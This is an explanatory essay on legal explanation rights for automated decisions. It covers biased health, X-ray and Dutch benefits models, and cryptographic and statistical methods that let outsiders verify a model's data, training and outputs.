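| Colorado SB 26-189 | An explanation of an adverse decision, from January 2027 | Developers' documentation for the organisations that use their systems |

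The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued in 2019 that the dispute over the right to explanation had obscured the GDPR's provisions for systemic accountability. She reads the law as combining individual rights with oversight of the whole system, through impact assessments, internal oversight and regulators with investigative powers. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) found that European explanation duties in general also serve two purposes. They help the recipient understand a decision and act on it, and they help the reviewing authority check that it is lawful.

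*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports Kaminski's reading, since a company that claims secrecy must open its records to a regulator or court. But the GDPR's systemic half is weaker than Articles 10 to 12 of the AI Act. Companies write their own impact assessments and need not publish them. A regulator can ask a lender how it chose the label it trained its network to predict, but the GDPR does not specifically require the lender to have recorded that label. The GDPR may also change, since in August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a draft regulation to amend it, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

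### Is the right to explanation a fiction?

Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that a company formally complies with the law while the consumer learns almost nothing useful. He argues that developers built methods such as SHAP and LIME for their own purposes and that lay people can't interpret the results. In his earlier studies, even lawyers were unsure how to interpret passages that software had marked as important. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of legal experts' views on explanations under the GDPR, likewise found that the explanations it tested were hard to understand and gave too little information.

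Górski proposes justification instead, which he separates from causal explanation much as Müller and Krishnan do. His model is a court judgment, which has to set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't merely say that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to merely say that a credit score decided an application. The bank should explain why each kind of data is relevant, how it used the score and which contractual or legal rules it applied. For our applicant, this would include why the lender is entitled to count her debts against her.

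"Regulatory fiction" seems a fair description of what some companies send people, but it is out of date as a description of European law. Górski doesn't discuss *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under which a company that sends someone only a formula has not complied even formally. He also treats different kinds of technical explanation too much alike. A list of SHAP values may baffle a loan applicant, but she can understand and use "you would have got the loan with $8,000 less debt", which is also a technical explanation. Górski himself describes counterfactuals that tell people what to change. His evidence comes from lawyers reading highlighted text, and it doesn't show that borrowers find such counterfactuals useless.

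A plain counterfactual can still be a poor guide to how the model treats anyone else, as *f* and *g* showed. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues examined this gap between legal and technical standards by reviewing what European and German law would need from explanation methods in several areas, including data protection, product liability and the duty of company directors to check that advice is plausible. Each area needed different properties, and existing methods did not fully provide them. They fell short mainly in faithfulness and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation.

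Sovrano and colleagues are more optimistic. They scored ten methods against the AI Act and ranked SHAP highest for Article 86, at 0.80 out of 1, ahead of anchors at 0.68. But the scores are comparative judgements that ChatGPT proposed and the researchers revised, and the researchers warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP got full marks for avoiding false positives and false negatives, but even exact SHAP values do not always show how the model treats nearly identical applicants. A method that generates counterfactuals got the lowest possible mark for stability, although the Court's example of a sufficient explanation is close to a counterfactual.

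Górski's justifications would also have a problem with faithfulness. He suggests that a language model could write them from the applicant's file and the output of explanation software, with a layer of logical rules to reduce errors. The text could cite an applicant's heavy debts, an excellent reason for refusal, when the network had responded to her college. A judge who gives good reasons has usually done much of what the law requires, and those reasons can be appealed on their merits. But a lender breaks the Court's requirement to explain what it "actually applied" if its network did not use the reasons it gives, however good they are. The applicant is also less likely to suspect this when the reasons sound good.

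## Which faults can an accurate explanation miss?

Even if a company does everything the Court of Justice asks, and every explanation it sends is faithful to the model, it could still have trained the model to predict the wrong thing, trained it on misleading data, or given it an input the company had no right to use. Researchers and regulators have documented the first fault in an American health programme, the second in software for reading chest X-rays, and the third in the Dutch benefits system. Only the X-ray software is known to have used deep networks, but the other two faults would be no easier to see in a deep network.

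### A health score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers run care programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors to consider whether they would benefit.

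The software's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs. The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They checked whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same outcomes. Their costs were roughly equal. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the next year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients with a given score also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, anaemia and kidney function.

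These results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, jobs and childcare. They also point to distrust and discrimination in healthcare. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

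Imagine a Black woman with diabetes and kidney disease who falls short of automatic enrolment. A faithful feature attribution might give her these hypothetical figures:

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Average patient | $7,650 |
| Diabetes with complications | +$4,200 |
| Kidney disease | +$2,900 |
| Few specialist visits last year | −$1,750 |
| Her score | $13,000 |

Every line of the explanation could be correct. It doesn't mention race, and changing a patient's recorded race wouldn't change any score, because the software never receives it. An alert reader might wonder why seeing fewer specialists should mean needing less help, or why a health score is in dollars, though the hospital could remove the second clue by showing points instead. Even if the patient worked out that the score predicted cost, she couldn't tell from her own figures that cost understates need more for Black patients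 than for White ones.

She would also have trouble contesting the decision under Freiesleben and colleagues' standard. They judge a decision by the decision maker's own target, and the prediction of her costs may have been right.

Doctors who reviewed patients individually did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%.

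To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, again without race as an input, that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
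| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but it also missed more of the most expensive patients. The new label may still not have removed the whole gap. In a separate simulation, the researchers took the group that the original software had selected automatically and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%.

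The manufacturer had some reason to choose cost as the label, since these programmes exist partly to save money and an industry evaluation of ten leading products also measured how well they predicted cost. The software would have been suitable if saving money had been the only aim. The fault was a mismatch between the label and the stated purpose, and to find it the researchers needed the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later outcomes. They had all of these through the hospital, which is rare for outsiders, and they finished their analysis before contacting the manufacturer.

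The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the manufacturer and the researchers began working on a better one. The 2025 Earnest case also included an allegation about the label.

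### X-rays from two sources

In 2020 several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out that any consistent difference between the two collections then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. A network can therefore score well by learning which collection an image came from.

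They trained networks the same way, with positive images from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from a collection of more than 112,000 taken at a single American hospital. The networks did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. Performance also fell when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it is unlikely that the networks failed merely because the Spanish cases were harder to see.

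Saliency maps, feature attributions that score each part of an image, helped the researchers see what had gone wrong. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. Others highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two collections.

They then checked this lead by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, no more than four had a larger effect on either image.

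They also trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa, which amounts to a visual counterfactual explanation. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also added and removed markers and changed the edges of the image. The original networks reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

Explanations helped reveal this fault, but it took many of them, together with the tests on Spanish images and the edited X-rays. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images". A patient whose own map highlighted a marker would have good reason to be suspicious. But somebody would have to compare the two collections to find out why the marker predicted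 COVID-19, and test the network elsewhere to find out how much it depended on such clues.

Some shortcuts are harder to spot. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and an explanation of one that used sex as a shortcut might highlight ordinary anatomy. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the old hospital and the new one, the shortcut would work at both, so testing at the new hospital wouldn't expose it either. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn against relying on outside test data alone.

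Anyone with the skill could use the researchers' evidence, because the image collections were public and other groups had published the method for building the models. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the researchers audited hundreds of models. These were their own reconstructions, so the study shows a weakness in the method but does not measure harm to patients. At least one of the published systems, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

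Later models have had the same problem. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined saliency maps for images from hospitals in Leeds. The maps consistently highlighted relevant parts of the lungs, but some also highlighted breathing tubes, heart-monitor wires and written annotations.

### Nationality in a Dutch risk score

The Dutch tax authorities pay an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 they used a "risk classification model" to look for mistakes in applications. It learned from past correct and incorrect applications and gave points for several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model sent the applications with the highest scores to an official for review. Neither the official nor the parents learned why the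 score was high.

An accurate explanation could have exposed this fault, unlike the other two. A complete feature attribution showing points for "not a Dutch citizen" would have given a parent direct evidence against the tax authorities. But an explanation can be accurate and still omit nationality. Suppose the model selected anyone with at least 10 points and added 2 for not being Dutch. A non-Dutch parent with 14 points would have had 12 if she were Dutch, and would still have been selected. A counterfactual explanation would therefore have had to mention some other change, and a list of her four main reasons might not have included nationality. Citizenship alone would have decided the outcome only for non-Dutch parents with 10 or 11 points, although the model used it for everyone.

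The official evidence came from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, which received a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authorities told it in writing that they held no data on dual nationality for Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Almost two years later, the director of the benefits office admitted that the first statement was incorrect and the second not quite complete. The data protection authority's July 2020 report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, records that investigators made four written demands for information, visited the offices twice, interviewed staff and inspected the computer systems.

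They found that the model had used the citizenship indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018. The authority judged this unnecessary, because a less intrusive method was available, and discriminatory, because the distinction had no objective justification. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), its decision to impose fines, it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other misuses of nationality data. The minister accepted the findings. He explained that the indicator had come from the results of earlier checks, and regretted that it had no proper basis.

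In a separate investigation, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights obtained data on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and 2018. The first data set took about five months to arrive, and investigators had to work inside the tax authorities' own systems. The odds that the risk model would select a person of foreign descent were 8.39 times the odds for a person of Dutch descent in 2014, and 5.74 times in 2018.

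The citizenship indicator may not explain all of this. The 2014 figure predates the period for which the data protection authority established that the indicator was used, so either the model already used it or something else contributed. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, and an accurate explanation would have shown them that their citizenship had counted in their favour. The Institute concluded that the figures supported a presumption of indirect discrimination, so the tax authorities had to justify their treatment of each person who complained.

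The model was one part of a larger scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments for small mistakes. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021 and promised victims at least €30,000 each. Government profiling continued. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) found discrimination in another profiling system, at the agency that administers student finance. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

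### Why one decision may not show the fault

A single decision can sometimes show that a model used nationality, but it can't show the fault in the health programme. Let *f* be the model, *r* a particular score, and *H* the number of chronic conditions a patient turns out to have the following year. The gap that Obermeyer and colleagues measured is

E[*H* | *f* = *r*, Black] − E[*H* | *f* = *r*, White],

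where E stands for the average. Neither race nor *H* is an input to *f*. Two hospitals could therefore run exactly the same software and give the same explanation to any two patients with the same file, yet have different gaps, because Black patients might find it harder to get care in one city than in the other. Even a perfect account of how *f* treats every possible file would not tell the hospitals apart. Somebody has to combine the scores with race and later health for a large number of patients.

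The X-ray fault also depends on facts outside the model. One image can show that a network responds to a marker, but it cannot show that the marker is correlated with COVID-19 in the training collections and unrelated to it elsewhere.

Design choices are also easy to miss because feature attributions and counterfactuals explain a score by comparing it with the scores of other files, real or imagined. The manufacturer chose cost as the label before it scored anyone, and the choice was the same for every patient, so it never shows up as a difference between two files. Cobbe and colleagues take a wider view, based on English administrative law, in which courts treat a decision as a process that begins well before anyone decides a particular case.

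Arguably, a good explanation should include the design choice. The hospital could tell its doctors, in one sentence, that the score predicts next year's costs. That would be easy to understand and might well prompt a doctor to ask whether cost is a fair measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of nearly 50,000 patients to answer that question.

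## How can outsiders verify data, objectives and constraints?

Few outsiders get the access that the hospital gave Obermeyer and colleagues. Most have to work with whatever the company under examination hands over. Verification therefore depends on somebody keeping the right records and on outsiders being able to tell that the records are genuine.

### What to record, and when

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable if the organisation keeps the records a reviewer would need at each stage. In the English administrative law they draw on, courts mostly ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether the decision was right. For example, a court can ask whether officials considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can ask the same of a lender by checking which inputs the designers chose, what data they trained the network on and what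 staff did with the scores. Most of these checks do not require anyone to understand the network's inner workings.

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. For our lender, the records might look like this:

| Stage | What the lender would record | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Its reasons for wanting a network, impact assessments, contracts with suppliers | Whether anybody considered who might lose out |
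| Model building | The source of the 200,000 loans, the definition of default, how staff filled in missing incomes, the models they tried and dropped, test results | Whether the label measured repayment or a loan officer's opinion |
| Decision-making | Each file and score, the threshold and model version in force, any change made by staff | Whether one applicant faced a different threshold from the rest |
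| Investigation | Earlier audits, their findings, what the lender then changed or disclosed | Whether the lender already knew about a fault |

Standard forms exist for recording some of this information. A datasheet describes a data set's purpose, contents, cleaning, labelling and suitable uses. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended use, its test data and how well it performed for different groups. Cobbe and colleagues find these forms useful but incomplete, because the people who collect data often don't know what others will later build with it.

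They also insist on recording what staff actually do, which can differ from what the manual says. But they don't want organisations to record everything, because a huge archive is expensive, exposes private information and can make the document a reviewer needs hard to find.

The lender still writes all these records itself. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that a log is an ordinary computer file, and anyone with access can rewrite it to describe events that never happened.

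### Why source code and testing fall short

Kroll and colleagues think that making a lender publish its software would achieve less than people expect, because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. The Heartbleed security flaw came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could inspect, yet it went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding such mistakes missed it. Source code is even less informative with machine learning, because it contains the learning method but not the rule the computer learned. Publishing both the code and the weights would still not show that the lender used them on a particular applicant.

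Testing shows what a program does, but only for the inputs tested. Testing every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs would take about 36 years at a million loan files a second, and real files also contain dollar amounts, which add many more combinations. Tests limited to inputs and outputs also reveal little about why two applicants got different decisions.

Kroll and colleagues cite Rice's theorem that no procedure can correctly decide whether every possible program has a given non-trivial behaviour. People can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones written with proof in mind. *Accountable Algorithms* mainly recommends building systems that produce evidence as they run, since outsiders can do much less with a system that already exists.

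### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and a visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues most want to establish procedural regularity. This requires that one rule be fixed in advance for everyone, that anyone with the rule and the inputs be able to reproduce each decision, and that no interested party control any random choices.

The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. The lender puts a file and a random key through a public formula and publishes the short string of characters it returns. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. If the lender later reveals the file and the key, anyone can rerun the formula to check the string. Finding a different file and key that produce the same string is computationally infeasible, so the lender can't replace a discriminatory rule with a neutral one after somebody complains.

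A commitment doesn't stop the lender from sealing gibberish or claiming to have lost the key. A court could punish the lender and assume the worst about the contents, but preventing this from the start would be better. A zero-knowledge proof does so by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender makes three commitments: *A* to its decision rule, *B* to the applicant's file and *C* to the decision. It then proves that applying the rule in *A* to the file in *B* gives the decision in *C*, while all three stay sealed. If the lender gives the applicant the keys to *B* and *C*, she can check that *B* contains her true details and *C* matches her letter. If every applicant's proof refers to the same *A*, which the lender published before anybody applied, the lender applied the same rule to all of them.

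Random choices need separate treatment because dishonest operators can rerun a random process until they get the result they want. Kroll and colleagues illustrate this with the Diversity Visa Lottery, in which the US State Department awarded 50,000 immigrant visas a year. In their 2016 account, the Department grouped applicants by country of birth, put each group in random order and took the required number from the top of each list. The software got its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so rerunning it would not reproduce the same winners. Publishing the list of applicants would have invaded their privacy. Some people suspected that the government picked its friends, and this suspicion could expose winners to reprisals at home. The Department had also initially reported incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors.

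Kroll and colleagues' redesign combines several safeguards. One way to run it would be:

1. The Department rewrites the software so that every random choice follows from one starting number, the seed. Well before the lottery, it publishes a commitment to the source code.
2. It picks a secret random number and publishes a commitment to that too, before anyone applies.
3. After applications close, it publishes a commitment to all of them.
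4. Independent organisations draw another random number at a public ceremony. The seed combines this number with the Department's secret one.
5. The software gives each applicant a ticket calculated from the seed and the application itself, then ranks the tickets.
6. The Department announces the winners and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, chose them.
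7. If there is a dispute, a court or auditor opens the commitments and checks that the code follows the statute.

In a toy version, five applicants compete for two visas, and their applications reduce to the numbers 12, 35, 58, 77 and 90. The Department's sealed number is 41 and the public draw gives 23, so the seed is their sum, 64. Each applicant's ticket is the remainder when the seed times their number is divided by 101.

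| Applicant | Ticket with seed 64 | Ticket with seed 118 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 61 | **2** |
| 35 | **18** | 90 |
| 58 | 76 | 77 |
| 77 | 80 | 97 |
| 90 | **3** | **15** |

The two lowest tickets win, so the visas go to applicants 90 and 35. If the Department could choose its number after the public draw, it could pick 95 instead of 41, which would make the seed 118 and give a visa to applicant 12. The commitment in the second step prevents this. Tickets must also be calculated from the applications, because officials who could hand out identification numbers afterwards could give a winning one to a friend. A real lottery would need a much less predictable formula.

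Kroll and colleagues point out one gap in the scheme. The Department could add invented applications ("shills") and give any visa that a shill wins to a person of its choice, and every proof would still be valid. Showing that nobody has added extra entries is harder, though Kroll and colleagues note that researchers on secure voting have developed methods for this.

Even if a lender doesn't choose borrowers by lottery, chance plays a part when it trains a neural network, because training starts from random weights. The lender could train a hundred equally accurate networks and keep the one it prefers, perhaps because using that one would mean refusing more people from a certain area. Fixing the random seed in advance would prevent this.

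### Proving what a network computed

For a neural network, commitment *A* must cover every weight and the threshold. The lender must then prove that it carried out a long chain of multiplications correctly, and the proof should be much easier to check than to produce.

A check that Freivalds published in 1977 shows how this is possible. Suppose one layer of the lender's network takes a table *X*, with 500 values for each of 1,000 applicants, and multiplies it by a table *W* of 500 × 500 weights to get a table *Y*. Redoing the calculation takes 250 million multiplications. Instead, the checker draws a list *r* of 500 random numbers and tests whether

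*X*(*Wr*) = *Yr*,

which takes only 1.25 million. If even one entry of *Y* is wrong, the two sides can agree only by luck. With whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, meaning that the computer keeps only remainders after dividing by *p*, the chance is at most 1 in *p*. A common choice for *p* is about 2.1 billion.

Here the checker still needs to see *W*. Proof systems for neural networks also use random challenges, but combine them with commitments so that the checker doesn't need to see the weights. For steps that aren't multiplications, they use tables of permitted values. A zero-knowledge system also masks the messages so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

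Most recent work concerns language models, whose customers have a problem similar to our applicant's. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a user can't check whether the advertised model wrote an answer or a routing service swapped in a cheaper one.

Proving times have fallen quickly, though researchers measured them on different hardware and for different claims. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took about 104 to 526 seconds to prove GPT-2 models, from small to large, on 16 tokens (words or parts of words), using 32 processor threads. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for the earlier system zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence on a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents.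 The largest model so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Solberg reports that Anthropic's system, FlashProve, handles it at about 111 tokens a second on one processor.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | Approximates some functions |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | Not zero-knowledge; a proof takes up 135 MiB |
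| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B | About 111 tokens/s | By default, each proof checks one generated token |

These proofs still take much longer to produce than the computation itself. Solberg's take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast commercial setup needs to read the same text. Proving time is probably not the main obstacle for our lender, because its network has about 1/40,000 as many weights as Solberg's and makes one calculation per applicant instead of one per token.

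Another difficulty is that the proofs require whole numbers, while ordinary networks use rounded decimals whose last digits can change with the order in which a chip adds things up. The operator therefore has to convert the model and use the converted version in practice. Solberg's conversion picked the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time on a standard text, although on two other models it stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original in tests of knowledge and arithmetic. If a lender makes decisions with the original network but runs the proofs on the converted one, the proofs don't verify those decisions. The difference would matter most to applicants near the threshold.

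Not all of these systems hide the model, either. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover them. He therefore recommends the system for open models and for auditors.

Proving only a random sample of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the operator commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals only those on a sampled path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, but each proof was about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. Song's design also uses spot checks, and it keeps the weights hidden. If a provider falsifies half of the computation, each check has an even chance of missing it, so the probability that 105 checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song wants the probability to be that low because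 the provider could make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts in private and submit only one that passes.

Spot checks allow some cheating by design. Under Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in one category on every response and still pass. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth takes 2,073 checks instead of 315, and makes proofs about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, falsify far more than half. That may be true of a company cutting costs, but a lender might want to treat one applicant in 50 differently for other reasons, so every decision would need its own proof.

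### Proving how a network was trained

None of this shows how the network got its weights. To show that, the lender would commit to its 200,000 loans, including their labels, and to its training objective and seed, then prove that training with them produced the committed weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls this substantially harder than proving inference, because training is long, often random and far more complex. The proof has to cover the prediction at every training step, the calculation of how to change each weight, and the change itself.

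Proving that a model was trained as claimed takes too long to be practical for large models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen (2024) takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a result of training instead of the training itself. The auditor says what the test will measure, the developer commits to its model's weights, and the auditor then reveals the test data. Because the developer commits before seeing the data, it can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves what score the committed model gets. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

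A regulator could use this to measure how accurately our lender's network predicts default for two groups of borrowers, on loan files the lender has never seen. The result would be good evidence about the network's performance, but it would not reveal whether the lender had trained the network on loan officers' opinions, because a network trained that way might score reasonably well.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a more direct way to check how a model was trained, without cryptographic proofs of each step. The developer gives a verifier the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The developer must also fix its random seed in a way the verifier can check.

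The verifier can then retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the result is close to the saved one. Retraining everything would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier has to choose which stretches to retrain. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the developer falsified ten of them. Retraining 20 at random would catch a falsified stretch only about 18% of the time. The verifier would have to retrain about 260 to have a 95% chance of catching one.

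Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's second test takes less computation because it needs no retraining. Networks temporarily overfit to the data they were just trained on, so a checkpoint should predict examples from the latest stretch of training unusually well. If it doesn't, the developer probably didn't train on them then. In experiments, their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier research on proving that a developer had done its own training.

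The evidence is statistical, though. Rounding differences keep an honest rerun from matching exactly, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance, and a developer might be able to hide a small change within it. The memorisation test is better at showing that the declared data was used than at ruling out other data. The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep secret.

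The survey also describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits cryptographically to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data or weights. For instance, a regulator could ask what share of the loans in a lender's training data went to people under 25.

Even a perfect proof of training would not answer the most important questions about the data. The manufacturer of the health software could have proved that it trained the software on genuine insurance claims to predict next year's cost, but that proof would not have helped Black patients. A commitment fixes the contents of a data set, but it does not show that the entries are true, that the company had a right to use them or that the labels mean what people assume. Similarly, a proof that training minimised a given objective does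 not show what the trained model tends to optimise for.

Closing some of these gaps takes ordinary investigation. An auditor could draw loans at random from the committed data set and compare each label with the borrower's bank records. Someone also has to read the label's definition and judge whether it suits the purpose.

### Every possible file, or a sample of them

Regulators also want to know whether a model obeys its constraints. Proof suits claims about all possible files, such as "the lender never lets sex affect a decision", while sampling suits claims about a rate, such as "sex affects fewer than 2% of decisions".

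Some constraints are easy to verify. If sex isn't an input, changing it can't change any score, and a list of the inputs is enough to prove this. Other constraints are harder to verify, such as the guarantee that the applicant's score never changes by more than 0.004 for each extra $1,000 of debt. She couldn't check this herself, but an examiner with the model's weights might be able to.

Take a tiny network in which debt feeds two hidden units. For each $1,000 of debt, the first unit's total rises by 0.02 and the second's falls by 0.01. Each unit passes on its total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network multiplies the results by 0.5 and 0.8, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability, and that last step multiplies any change by at most a quarter. A quick way to bound the effect of debt is to ignore the signs:

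(0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.0045.

This limit holds for every possible file, but it is too loose to prove the guarantee of 0.004. A more careful examiner notices that the two effects have opposite signs. She checks all four combinations of units being on or off and finds that the largest effect is 0.02 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.0025, so the guarantee holds. The lender's real network has 2,000 hidden units and up to 2²⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰²) combinations. Examiners of large networks therefore depend on shortcuts, which can fail to prove a constraint that the network satisfies.

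Kroll and colleagues point out that the lender could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its sealed weights pass the examiner's check without revealing the weights. They also describe an option between proof for all inputs and sampling, in which the lender proves with each decision that the result would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. These proofs cover everyone who actually applied, but not other files the network might be given.

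An auditor who can't get a proof can take a sample. Suppose she wants to know the share *q* of applicants for whom changing the recorded sex would change the decision. She reruns *n* randomly chosen files both ways and finds a share *q̂*. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that she is off by ε or more:

P(|*q̂* − *q*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

To be within 0.02 with 95% confidence, she sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for *n*:

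*n* = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) = 3.689 / 0.0008 ≈ 4,611.

The number of files she needs doesn't depend on how many applicants the lender has. It is also a cautious number, because the bound holds for any true rate. If she knew the rate was near 10%, she would need only about 865 files by the usual approximation.

Now suppose she tests 4,612 files and sex makes no difference in any of them. She can be 95% confident that sex decides the outcome in less than about 0.065% of cases. That is an excellent result, but among 200,000 applicants it still allows for up to about 130 people whose sex decided the outcome, and she could rule them out only by testing every applicant's file.

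Comparing groups takes more data. To estimate the gap between two groups' refusal rates to within 0.02, she could estimate each rate to within 0.01, which by the same bound takes about 21,900 people from each group. A small lender may not have that many applicants from a minority in ten years. She could instead examine every past decision. That would give her the exact gap so far, but she could not be sure whether the rule or chance produced it. The comparison is still worthwhile because changing the recorded sex or race in a file does not expose a proxy such as the default rate at the applicant's college.

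These calculations all assume a random sample, so the lender must not choose the files. It could first commit to its complete log of decisions, and a public draw could then pick the cases, as in the visa lottery. The lender might still leave awkward cases out of the log. If every applicant received a receipt, some of those whose cases were missing could notice.

### What an auditor may see

How much an outsider can verify depends on their access to the system. Kroll and colleagues note that anyone who can see inside a system can run every test available to someone who can't, and can design better ones. Companies may refuse this access to protect trade secrets and their customers' privacy, or because they worry that applicants who know the formula will manipulate it.

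| Access | What it allows | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspection | Reading the records, relabelling samples, proving limits from the weights, partial retraining | Expensive; the public has to trust the auditor |
| Published summary of training data | Anyone can notice a missing region or a doubtful source | The company writes it, and it omits individual records |
| Queries only | Testing how the model treats chosen inputs | Says nothing about data or labels; the company may treat test queries differently |
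| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone can check one exact claim without seeing the model | Costly for large models; useless for a claim nobody thought to define |

Published summaries disclose the least information and let outsiders verify the least. The template that the European Commission issued in July 2025 asks developers of general-purpose models to describe their main data sources and name the web domains that supplied most of the scraped content. A newspaper might find its own site listed. A summary of our lender's data could show that all 200,000 loans came from one state, but nobody could use it to find a mislabeled loan.

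Query access protects trade secrets better than inspection does, but as with Stewart's proposed right to query, the lender could run a compliant model for the auditor and a different one for customers. Commitments address this well because the lender would have to prove that both sets of answers came from the same sealed weights.

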